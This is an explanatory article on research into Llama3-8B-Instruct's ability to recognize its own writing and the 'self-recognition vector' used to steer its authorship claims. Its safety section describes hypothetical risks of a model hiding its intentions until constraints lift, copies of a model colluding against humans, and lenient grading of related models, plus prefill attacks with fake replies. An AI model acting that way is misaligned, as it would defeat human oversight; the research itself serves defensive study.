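# The self-recognition vector in Llama3-8B-Instruct

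## The question and the tools used to study it

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025), Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery report that Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024, can tell its own writing from human writing better than chance. They also found a single direction in the model's internal activations, which they called the self-recognition vector. By adding or subtracting it, they could make the model claim or deny having written a text.

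Ackerman (2024) reported the first results in *Investigating the Ability of LLMs to Recognize Their Own Writing*, an interim report posted on July 30, 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The project was part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a research program in Berkeley. At this stage, Ackerman studied only the model's behavior, testing whether it could recognize its own text and whether simple cues such as length could explain its success. He left the study of the model's internals to future work. The October 2024 preprint, with Nina Panickssery as second author, added the vector and the experiments that use it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper in 2025.

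### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When researchers ask the model whether it wrote a passage and allow only "Yes" or "No", they can read the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself, and so see how much more likely one was than the other.

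Llama3-8B keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each of its 32 layers in turn uses this list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds to the numbers in the list. The list is called the residual stream, and its numbers at a given layer are called activations. By the last layer, the final token's list must contain whatever determines the next token, such as whether it is "Yes" or "No".

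Such a list can also be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers, each giving how far one entry moves. Many researchers who study the insides of models work on the assumption that some features of a text, such as politeness, correspond to directions, so that the activations lie further along the direction when the feature is present.

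Ackerman and Panickssery used contrastive pairs to find a direction of this kind, a method they took from *Activation Addition* (Turner et al., 2024) and *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023). The researcher collects two sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose each list of activations had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 5, 1) for texts the model wrote and (2, 1, 1) for texts people wrote. The difference is (0, 4, 0). Topic, tone and other features that vary without favoring either set have largely averaged out, and the remaining difference between the sets is in the second entry.

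The method's weakness is that the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the model's texts all ended in a question mark, for example, the vector would reflect that as well as authorship. Finding a direction this way also establishes only a correlation. Steering, or adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs, tests whether the direction can drive the behavior. Removing the direction tests whether the model ordinarily relies on it. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery ran both tests.

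The study depends on the difference between the two versions of Llama3-8B that Meta published. The base model has learned only to predict text. The chat model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, is the same model after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. During post-training, a model typically produces its own answers, and its developers adjust it toward the answers people prefer. If a model has any knowledge of how it writes, post-training is the most likely source.

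Neither version remembers earlier sessions. When the chat model saw a summary it had written earlier, its activations held no record of writing it, so the model had to judge from the text, the source article and whatever it had retained from training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar-looking but different experiments, in which researchers put words into a model's own reply. It reports that models tell intended from unintended output by checking their words against earlier activations, and offers this check as a possible explanation of self-recognition. The check could work within a single conversation, but it cannot explain how a model recognizes text it wrote in an earlier session.

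### Earlier work on self-recognition

The first of the studies on which Ackerman and Nina Panickssery built grew out of a practical worry about grading. Developers often use one language model to score the output of another, and models tend to give their own output higher marks than human judges think it deserves. Arjun Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favor these texts because they recognize them. (Arjun Panickssery and Nina Panickssery are different people, and only she worked on the vector.)

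GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then had to pick out its own summary when it was paired with one by another model or a person, with each pair shown in both orders. All three did better than 50%, and GPT-4 reached 73.5% against the mix of alternatives. Human summaries were the easiest for the models to distinguish from their own, and the only ones Llama 2 could distinguish.

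Models did worse when they saw one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 kept any real accuracy. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary stayed below 0.2 whoever the author was, while the averages for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were above 0.7 for every source. Counting yes and no answers would mostly measure a model's general tendency to claim or deny authorship, so it makes more sense to ask whether its confidence is higher for its own texts than for texts by others.

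After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them. The same relationship held for models that the researchers had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues read this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but said that proving it would require tools for examining models' internals, which did not yet exist. They used "self" only to mean that the same model had written and judged the text, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself.

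In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine and colleagues (2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one test, a model reads the opening of a text by a human author, writes a continuation, and later has to tell its continuation from the real one. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery considered this harder than recognizing summaries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the results were mixed across models, though some were clearly above chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) adds that the successes were in larger models and that the outcome could depend on the prompt.

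The main dissent, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, July 2024), adapted the security questions that banks use to check who is calling. Ten models, including Llama 3 8B, each wrote questions whose answers were meant to let them identify themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing the purpose, and each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. A filter removed answers in which a model gave its name or its maker's. Each model made more than 45,000 choices.

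To compare results from tests with different numbers of options, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a random score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0, and scores for the model's own answers come from one with mean *X*. The model is guessing when *X* = 0, and it picks its own answer more reliably as *X* grows.

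Several models picked their own answers more than 50% of the time, but others scored well below 50%, which counted against reading the high scores as self-recognition. A model that cannot recognize itself should score 50%, so one that scores lower must be choosing other models' answers for some reason. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. The models favored one another's answers in roughly the same order, which resembled public rankings of ability. That order hardly changed when the researchers asked which answer the model preferred instead of which it had written. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were looking for the best answer, whoever had written it. They suspected that this came from post-training, which rewards a model for giving answers people like and so might teach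 it to equate "mine" with "best".

In their tests with answers of at most 100 words, Llama 3 8B chose correctly 55% of the time when its answer had no telltale opening, and 65% of the time when its answer began with the kind of preamble chat models often write. It also strongly favored whichever option came first.

It is unclear how far this contradicts the positive results. Davidson and colleagues compared models only with other models, whereas Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found human text the easiest to rule out. On that point, both sets of results can be right. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery also found that their model had much more trouble with text by other models once they had trimmed all the texts to equal length. But GPT-4 did distinguish its summaries from those of other models. Davidson and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for the discrepancy, including the summarization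 task, the short and structured texts, and the smaller number of models. The ranking of models can also change with genre. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) had found that GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on ten-sentence fables, where GPT-4 scored below 50%.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models generally fail to recognize their own text. It also reports that they tend to attribute high-quality text to GPT or Claude, a bias much like the one Davidson and colleagues described. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the passage that an editor model had changed in a story they had written. All six did better than chance, by margins that varied widely with the pairing of author and editor.

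### Recognition and discrimination

Ackerman and Nina Panickssery set out to explain how a model succeeds when it does, which none of these experiments was designed to show. They distinguish "true" self-recognition, in which a model matches a text against knowledge of its own writing style, from discrimination, in which it only detects that two sets of texts differ, or that one is more human-like.

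A teacher has two unsigned essays, one by a pupil and one by a stranger. If she knows how the pupil writes, she can tell which essay is the pupil's, and she could judge either one on its own. If she has never read the pupil's work, she may still notice that one essay is stiffer and longer than the other, and guess. She may even guess right every time if she happens to assume that pupils write stiffly. A test that records only right and wrong answers would then give her the same perfect score in both cases.

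A language model could also score well without any familiarity with its own writing. It was trained on an enormous amount of human prose, so it could identify as its own the texts that don't resemble that prose. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the base model was trained on the same human prose. If familiarity with human writing were enough, the base model should do as well as the chat model, and a gap between them would point to something learned in post-training.

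That comparison does not rule out that post-training teaches the model the style of AI assistants in general rather than its own. The vector comes from contrasting the model's texts with human texts, and developers train all chat models toward a similar style. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery think this similarity is compatible with true self-recognition, since a model that knows its own style would naturally confuse it with a near copy. That is a fair point, but it also means that success at distinguishing its own text from human text cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

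### Why it might matter for safety

Ackerman and Nina Panickssery treat self-recognition as an instance of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. A model that could distinguish training from deployment could hide its intentions and capabilities until its constraints were gone. Recognizing a writing style falls well short of knowing one's surroundings, and they say only that the first "might subserve" the second.

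Collusion is the more direct worry. A model that could tell a copy of itself from a human might share information with the copy and withhold it from the human. Davidson and colleagues describe "mirror risks", using the example of two copies of the same AI lawyer on opposite sides of a dispute. Once one copy realizes it is facing another, it can simulate the other's next move or work out what the opposing client has told the other copy in confidence. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues raise a similar concern about oversight, where a model may grade a closely related model too leniently.

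These arguments are about what could happen; the experiments did not show any model colluding. The arguments also depend on the distinction between recognition and discrimination. A model that can only tell assistant prose from human prose could detect that it was dealing with a machine, but not that the machine was a copy of itself. In real use, nobody would ask the model who wrote the text. In the interim report, Ackerman left for future work the question of whether a model recognizes its own writing unprompted.

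The same ability might have defensive uses. Some attacks on chat models insert fake replies into the conversation so that the model appears to have already complied with harmful requests. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery suggest subtracting the vector from the tokens a user supplies and adding it to those the model generates, which might keep the model from mistaking the fake replies for its own. They also suggest monitoring the vector for signs of an attack, since its activity could show who the model thinks is speaking. They present both ideas as hypotheses and did not test either against an actual attack.

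## Testing whether the model recognizes its own writing

### Texts and scoring

Ackerman and Panickssery had Llama3-8B-Instruct summarize texts from three datasets that include human-written responses: CNN articles (CNN), BBC articles (XSUM) and Wikipedia passages (DOLLY). CNN summaries have three or four short sentences, and XSUM summaries have one. DOLLY also includes requests to extract information. They also had the model continue the openings of texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), such as Reddit posts and parts of the EU AI Act. They used 1,000 texts each from CNN, XSUM and SAD and 1,188 from DOLLY. For some comparisons, they also used texts written by other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

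In the Paired presentation, the researchers give the model two texts labeled 1 and 2, along with the source text and the writer's instructions, and ask for the label of the one it wrote. They then compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". They show each pair in both orders because language models often favor an option because of its position. A model that always answered "1" would be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it would score 50%.

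A strong preference for one position can still hide some of the model's ability to recognize its own writing. Suppose the model gives its own text a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The published paper scores the two presentations separately, so the model gets one right and one wrong. The interim report mainly averaged the probabilities over both orders, as Arjun Panickssery and colleagues had done. The model's own text then averages 0.65 and the other text 0.35, so the pair counts as correct. Ackerman found that the two measures gave similar results.

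In Individual presentation, the model is shown one text and asked whether it wrote it. A trial counts as correct if the probability of "Yes" is higher for the model's own text than for the other author's. For example, 0.3 for the model's summary and 0.2 for the human one counts as correct, even though the model would have answered "No" to both. This keeps a general tendency to claim or deny authorship from affecting the score, but it also means that a model could score 100% while answering "No" to every text.

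### Length, and a reader from outside

In the first round of Paired tests, the model could distinguish its own texts from human texts in all four datasets, and from other models' texts in all but SAD. Some of this success came from length, because the model was more likely to choose a text as its own if it was long relative to the other text, and its texts were typically about one and a half times as long as the human ones on CNN, XSUM and SAD. The correlation between relative length and the model's choice was weak on CNN (0.10) and close to zero on SAD. It was strongest on DOLLY (0.41), where the human answers were usually longer and the preference for longer texts led to errors.

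Ackerman and Panickssery then trimmed every text to the same length, so that no text would stand out as longer or as the only one cut short. The model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other AI models, except for the base model, whose output sometimes breaks down. It could still distinguish its writing from human writing, with an accuracy of roughly 66–73% across the datasets in the interim report. Trimming improved the result on DOLLY.

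It is debatable whether using length was cheating. The base model also wrote longer texts than people did on CNN and XSUM and also used length, but it attributed the longer text to someone else, so it did worse on the untrimmed texts than on the trimmed ones. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the base model detected a difference but misinterpreted it, whereas the chat model had learned in post-training that it tends to write at length. This is plausible, but with only two options, a model with no information about its usual output would choose correctly half the time. The chat model's errors on DOLLY also suggest that, at best, it had a general expectation of writing more than people do, regardless of the task.

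Trimming removes only the differences that researchers think of. To see how much other differences might reveal about the source, Ackerman showed pairs of human and Llama texts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic, and asked which text came from an AI model. Sonnet did better than chance on all four datasets. It beat Llama's own score on SAD, roughly matched it on CNN and XSUM, and scored lower only on DOLLY. The published paper leaves this experiment out.

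Sonnet had no special familiarity with Llama's writing, so Llama's scores in the Paired test do not require such familiarity. Ackerman concluded that familiarity with human writing might be enough to pass. But Sonnet is also a chat model, and it could have relied on a resemblance between Llama's prose and its own. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the useful knowledge is of human writing or of assistant writing.

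The base model is the better test of whether familiarity with human writing is enough to recognize one's own. It failed to identify its own texts on trimmed pairs, possibly because its writing is more varied than the chat model's and so harder for any reader to pick out. To check this, Ackerman gave the base model the chat model's texts and asked which text in each pair an AI had written. The base model had little or no ability to tell.

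Another possible reason is that a base model has no training in answering questions, so it may carry information about authorship that it cannot turn into a "1" or a "2". Its consistent use of length counts somewhat against this, because it shows that the content of the texts affected the answers.

### One text at a time

In individual presentation, the model sees one text at a time and can't compare two directly, which makes it harder to succeed by noticing a contrast and guessing. The table gives the percentage of trials in which "Yes" was more probable for the model's own text than for the human one; random guessing would give 50%. In the last column, the model saw neither the source text nor the instructions, and the researchers added answers to questions from the website Quora (QA).

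| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| DOLLY | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| QA | – | – | 62.3 |

The chat model succeeded on three of the four datasets. Its score on the fourth, DOLLY, could easily be luck, because random guessing would give a score at least that far from 50% about 36% of the time. The base model scored at chance throughout. In the interim report, it labeled nearly every text as its own, regardless of who wrote it.

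The interim report had given higher figures for the chat model, 58–83%, with success on all four datasets. Both reports describe the same datasets, number of texts and scoring rule, and the published paper does not explain the drop. Its significance levels fit a sample of about 400 texts per dataset, not the stated 1,000 to 1,188, so the final test may have been smaller. A sample of 400 would still not explain the drop, because chance would typically move a score by about 2.5 percentage points, and the model's score on the dataset where it had reached 83% fell by at least 17. Anyone repeating the work would do best to compare their results with the published figures and expect a modest effect.

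Without context, the model performed at chance on the CNN and DOLLY summaries. It did as well as before on the SAD continuations, which are about 400 tokens long, and also succeeded on the QA answers. Ackerman and Panickssery had expected short summaries to be nearly impossible to attribute without the article. When the article is provided, a model can use the choice of facts as evidence as well as the wording. The results on CNN and XSUM may therefore depend more on which facts the model would have included than on familiarity with its style. The results on the longer texts are better evidence about style.

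The 40.6% on XSUM is odd because it is significantly below chance. Ackerman and Panickssery take it to mean that the model uses the article, when it has it, to override a misleading first impression. The score also shows that the chat model could tell the two sets of sentences apart without recognizing its own. It responded to a real difference between them but associated that difference with the wrong author, much as the base model did with length.

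### Perplexity and entropy

A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text should have low perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens in a whole text are under the model. A model could therefore identify its own writing by picking the text with the lower perplexity, even if it had no knowledge of its own style.

Choosing the text with lower perplexity would have worked very well on some of the datasets. Llama's text had the lower perplexity in 99% of the SAD pairs, 80% of the CNN pairs and 64% of the DOLLY pairs, but only 54% of the XSUM pairs. The model did not seem to follow this rule, however. Ackerman and Panickssery compared how much more predictable one text was with how strongly the model favored it. The correlation was never stronger than 0.16, and it was usually in the wrong direction, with the model slightly favoring the less predictable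 text. The model's accuracy also suggests that it did not use perplexity, since the rule would have made it almost perfect on SAD.

Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attributed models' preference for their own output largely to its low perplexity, meaning that the text is predictable to the model. Models favored such text whoever had written it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) reported in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models respond to their own writing in a closely related way.

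The researchers measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. If *p* is the probability of each possible next token, entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. It is zero when the model is certain, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible. Unlike perplexity, entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its predictions, not on which token actually comes next.

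Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model then read all the answers, including its own, as though they were its replies in a conversation. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model's prose being easier to predict would not explain this, because all five models should then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no comparable advantage for the chat version's text.

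The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion. Llama3-8B-Instruct is near the small end of this range, so its judgments may be a poor guide to how larger models use the same information.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also followed a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through its post-training. The effect was absent in the base model. It appeared after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After a second stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect appeared wherever the text was placed. Neither stage trained the model on answers it had just produced. This complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation that the chat model recognizes its writing because it saw its own outputs in post-training. If authorship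 judgments develop in the same way, the gap between the base and chat models shows that post-training matters, but not that the model needs to see its own writing.

### Detecting words put into the model's mouth

Lower entropy in the model's predictions doesn't show that the model can report who wrote a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested explicit reports with prefills, words that someone else places at the start of a model's reply. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to "think of a food" and began its reply with "Haggis is". They told the model there was a 50% chance that the opening was not its own, and had it end its reply by judging whether it had written the opening.

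A chat model usually selects a topic before it writes its first word. As it processes the question, it stores intermediate results for each token to use later. Asvin G. and Lindsey suspected that these results held the intended topic and that the model compared them with the reply. To test this, they replaced the stored results with those from a question that specifically asked about haggis, so that the prefilled reply matched the apparent intended topic.

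The researchers tried this on five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the replacement, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, the probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. Replacing the plan behind a reply the model had written freely could also make it report a prefill that did not exist. This worked on all eight topics tested, though on some the timing of the replacement mattered.

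The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore made the comparison when it produced the verdict, rather than continuously as it wrote. The researchers then split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the model's internal representations of entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, and the rest changed it as much as the full replacement had.

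Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this may settle the conflict over perplexity. A model's predictions can respond to how predictable its own text is, while its explicit answers about the text depend on something else. Llama3-8B-Instruct could then have a useful signal and still not use it when asked who wrote a passage, which is the pattern Ackerman and Panickssery found.

The suggestion fits both sets of results, but the experiment does not establish it. Detecting a prefill means comparing a reply with a plan from the same conversation, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's model judged texts from earlier sessions, for which it had no stored plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that one kind of explicit report does not depend on entropy, but they tested one much larger model on a few topics. It would take a separate test to show whether the same is true of authorship judgments. For now, the better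 reason to doubt that Llama3-8B-Instruct relies on perplexity is the direct evidence that its choices did not follow perplexity.

### Models that rarely claim a text

*Know Thyself?*, published in October 2025, reports the most discouraging results for self-recognition. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts asked for ordinary prose on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy. Each model then read texts from all ten models. In one test, it judged whether it had written a text itself, and in another, it identified which of the ten models had written the text.

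Since nine texts in ten came from another model, always answering "No" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Most answered "No" to nearly everything, while a few, such as GLM-4.5, claimed far too many texts as their own. When asked to name the author, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from random guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. They named GPT or Claude models in 94% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

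The 90% baseline makes the yes-or-no result look worse than it is. A model that claimed 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would be right only 76% of the time, yet it would be twice as likely to claim a text it had written as one it hadn't. Ackerman and Panickssery's scoring would detect that difference because it measures whether authorship has any influence on the model's probabilities, whereas the other project measured whether the model's answers were correct. Their scoring would also detect an influence too small to change any answer.

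The wording of the question also matters. In the interim report, Llama3-8B-Instruct answered "No" by default, whether or not it had written the text, and considered that it might be the author only when the prompt said so. The standard question in *Know Thyself?* did not mention this possibility. A second version listed all ten models and said that one of them was the author, but this hardly helped. The list would be of little use to a model that did not know its own name, and GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" was not a real model. It also reasoned that it should say "No" when unsure. *Know Thyself?* acknowledges that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

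Neither explanation accounts for the near-chance performance at naming authors, which is good evidence that these models could not tell one another's prose apart. This is compatible with Ackerman and Panickssery's results, since their model also largely lost this ability once length was no longer a clue. Much of the disagreement probably comes from using human text as the alternative. Ackerman and Panickssery also report that Sonnet 3.5 recognized its own DOLLY answers better than Llama3-8B-Instruct did, but in that test, too, the model may have needed only to tell an assistant's writing from a person's.

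Zhu and colleagues' study of edited stories falls between these results. Every model beat chance, but the models did worse as the stories grew longer and when the change came near the beginning or end. The task only requires picking out the passage that differs from the rest, so a model could succeed by detecting a break in style without identifying which style was its own.

### The model's explanations

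Ackerman asked the model how it decides whether it wrote a text, but the answers were no help. Shown a recipe it had written, Llama3-8B-Instruct denied writing it, saying that it doesn't usually provide specific recipes, although it readily does. It denied writing one CNN summary because it was brief and straightforward, then claimed another because it was concise and straightforward, though it had written neither. It also praised the second summary for having four lines of under 20 words each, when the summary had three lines and the first line had 26 words.

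Ackerman concluded that the model was confabulating, inventing plausible reasons for a judgment it had reached some other way. The larger models in *Know Thyself?* gave equally unreliable reasons. GPT-5 attributed one passage to Claude, citing the phrase "not merely X but Y", which it called a habit of Claude's. Gemini had written the passage, and it used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

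## Extracting the direction and using it to change authorship claims

### From pairs of texts to a vector

Ackerman and Panickssery built the self-recognition vector from 734 pairs of texts, each with one text by the chat model and one by a person. The pairs came from the four datasets, and the model had answered confidently and correctly on them in Individual presentation.

In those answers, "Yes" always went with the model's own text and "No" with the human text, so a direct comparison would also have picked up the difference between the two words. The researchers therefore asked about each text again, offering choices such as "Someone else" or "Me", labeled A and B. They varied the wording and put the claim of authorship under A as often as under B. The model answered about 68% of these questions correctly. It answered correctly for both texts in 290 of the 734 pairs, and the researchers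 used only those pairs.

The researchers ran the prompts through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last ten tokens. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for the model's texts, subtracted the average for the human texts, and scaled the difference to length 1. The 32 layers and ten positions gave 320 candidate vectors.

Because the sample includes only correct answers, the model claimed every text it had written and denied writing every human text. The direction found by subtraction could therefore represent who wrote the text, the answer the model was about to give, or both.

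The researchers made a "nuisance" vector for each layer to remove any remaining preference for particular answer words. They asked the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and words such as "I" and "My" or "He" and "Someone", and contrasted the activations just before it answered. They then removed the part of each candidate vector that lay along the nuisance vector.

In the formulas below, *d* is the average difference, *n* is the nuisance vector scaled to length 1, *h* is the list of activations for one token, and *m* is the multiplier. The dot product *d* · *n* multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives how far *d* extends along *n*. The toy example uses vectors of three numbers instead of 4,096, with *d* = (3, 4, 0), *n* = (1, 0, 0), *h* = (2, 1, 5) and *m* = 4.

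| Operation | Formula | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the nuisance part | *u* = *d* − (*d* · *n*) *n* | (3, 4, 0) becomes (0, 4, 0) |
| Scale to length 1 | *v* = *u* ÷ length of *u* | (0, 4, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0) |
| Steer | *h* + *m* *v* | (2, 1, 5) becomes (2, 5, 5) |
| Zero out | *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v* | (2, 1, 5) becomes (2, 0, 5) |

In the published description, the vector is scaled before the nuisance part is removed, and there is no mention of scaling it again. In the toy example, that order would leave (0, 0.8, 0), and a multiplier of 4 would add only 3.2. The direction is the same with or without a second scaling, but the multipliers would not be comparable.

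The paper is also inconsistent about which of the ten positions the researchers finally used. The main text gives the final token before the response. But the steering examples in the appendix use an offset of −2, which in programming ordinarily means the second-to-last token, and a table there labels the layer 16 vectors "penultimate". The prompt ends with markers that open the assistant's turn, and the vector is strongly active both at the output position and at the tag containing "assistant". Anyone repeating the work should try both positions, starting with the second-to-last, since the appendix gives it twice.

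The researchers also built a separate vector from each dataset and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.85 to 0.90 among the vectors from the three summary datasets, but only about 0.5 between those vectors and the one from the SAD continuations. An overlap of 0.5 is still substantial, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some of the overlap may come from the A/B question, which was the same for every dataset.

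### Steering and zeroing out

Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16 with multipliers of 3 to 6. In that range, adding the vector made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny it, regardless of who had written the text. Steering at early layers had little effect or the opposite of the intended one. The effect appeared suddenly at layer 14, peaked at layer 16 and dropped off quickly. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same pattern with new texts from the original datasets and with the Quora answers, which they had not used to build the vector.

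Larger multipliers were less effective. At layer 16, a smaller multiplier made the model claim to have written nearly all of the human texts, while a multiplier of 10 made it claim about 80%, compared with about 35% without steering. With a multiplier of 16, the model answered a question about the best AI assistant by repeating "and I am good" over and over.

The vector also changed free-form answers. The unsteered model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, perhaps at *The New York Times* or CNN. With the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

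This controls whether the model claims authorship, not how well it tells texts apart. A model that claims to have written every text is right about all its own texts and wrong about all the human ones, so it scores 50% on an equal mix, the same as guessing. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Cognitive Surgery*, another version of *From Implicit to Explicit*, and try to improve recognition itself.

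Their method first collects final-layer activations for texts by the model and by another author. For each group, it finds the few directions along which the activations are largest. For a new text, it measures how strongly the activations lie along each group's directions and assigns the text to the group with the stronger match. It then edits the activations so that the model gives the corresponding answer. Average accuracy in Individual presentation rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model of similar size.

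In this setup, however, the added procedure classifies the text's authorship, and the edit makes the model give the same answer. The higher scores show that the activations contain usable information about authorship, but not that the model has become better at using it.

*Represented but misread* (2026) gives further reason to distinguish a model's information about authorship from its answers. It compared an authorship direction, which separates AI text from human text, with a decision direction, which the model's answers follow. Steering along the authorship direction changed the answers more than control directions did in six of 17 test conditions. In all six, moving a text toward "AI" made the model answer "human" more often, and the authorship and decision directions pointed largely opposite ways. The evidence is tentative, since none of the six results would survive a correction for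 running 17 tests. But it shows why Ackerman and Panickssery's choice of pairs matters. They kept only correct answers, which ensured that authorship and decision pointed the same way in their sample.

Ackerman and Panickssery also zeroed out the vector at layer 16 to test whether the model ordinarily relies on it. The share of texts the model claimed fell from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets. Zeroing out the vector had no effect on unrelated control tasks or on the base model, whose authorship answers were already no better than chance. It also had no effect on the chat model at later layers, which suggests that the decision was already represented elsewhere in the model by then.

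The drop is good evidence that the chat model uses something along this direction when it claims a text. But claims fell for both the model's own texts and human texts, so this result is also about how willing the model is to claim texts. Zero may not be a neutral value, either. In the toy example, zeroing out changes (2, 1, 5) to (2, 0, 5), as steering with a multiplier of −1 would. If the model's activations usually have a positive amount of the vector at that point, removing it would push every answer toward denial. Replacing that amount with its average over many texts would be a fairer test of whether the vector carries information about particular texts.

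### Coloring the text

Steering near the answer could work simply by pushing the model toward an answer that means "me". Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a method called coloring. At every layer, they added or subtracted the layer 16 vector on each token of the text being judged, and left the output token unchanged.

Coloring changed the model's answers in both directions in Individual presentation, on both the SAD continuations and the Quora answers. It also worked in Paired presentation, where the model answers "1" or "2" and neither answer means "I wrote it" by itself. Coloring one of the two texts could make the model switch its choice. To switch, the model must connect the coloring with the text that carries it, so the vector does more than favor certain answer words.

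Ackerman and Panickssery describe this as changing what the model perceives or believes. A more cautious reading is that coloring attaches something like a label to the text, which the model uses when it answers. It is harder to establish whether the model also perceives the text's style differently.

Removing the vector from the text tokens had a much weaker effect. The researchers counted how often this lowered the probability of the correct answer, which should happen about half the time if the vector is irrelevant. In Individual presentation, it happened in 55.6% of SAD trials and 58.1% of Quora trials. In Paired presentation, it happened in 55.9% of Quora trials and 52.9% of SAD trials, and the SAD result was not statistically significant.

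Adding a vector can change a judgment even if the vector carries little of the information the judgment usually depends on. Suppose a model adds up 20 cues, each between −1 and 1, and claims to have written a text if the total is positive. Removing one cue matters only when the other 19 nearly cancel out. But setting that cue to 30 makes the model claim every text, since the others can subtract at most 19.

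The measurements are consistent with this. The vector was slightly more active on the model's own texts than on human ones, and its activity on the model's own SAD texts had a correlation of only 0.11 with the probability that the model would claim the text. Ackerman and Panickssery did not expect a vector made from a few hundred short texts to capture every sign of the model's style.

Other directions can carry far more information about authorship. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, averaged over each text, to separate the model's summaries of BBC articles from human ones. The summaries were only one or two sentences long. Given one of each kind, the classifier gave the model's summary the higher score more than 99% of the time, with or without the article. By the comparable measure, Llama3-8B-Instruct's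 own answers reached 61% on similar summaries, and only when it could see the article.

The comparison is uneven, because the classifier learned from thousands of labeled examples and only had to separate the model's text from human text. Still, a linear classifier is a single direction with a cutoff, so one direction can contain nearly all the information needed for that task. The experiment does not show that the model's answers depend on that direction. The self-recognition vector, by contrast, strongly affects the model's answers but is only weakly related to who wrote the text.

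### Steering a larger model by entropy

Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found similar control over authorship claims with a direction not derived from authorship. He grouped the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by entropy and took the main direction along which the groups differed. He then added or subtracted multiples of it at layers 0 to 28 of the model's 80, while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people.

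Without steering, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. The effect of steering depended heavily on which tokens Asvin G. applied it to. The table covers the cases where he reports the average probability of "Me" or describes it clearly.
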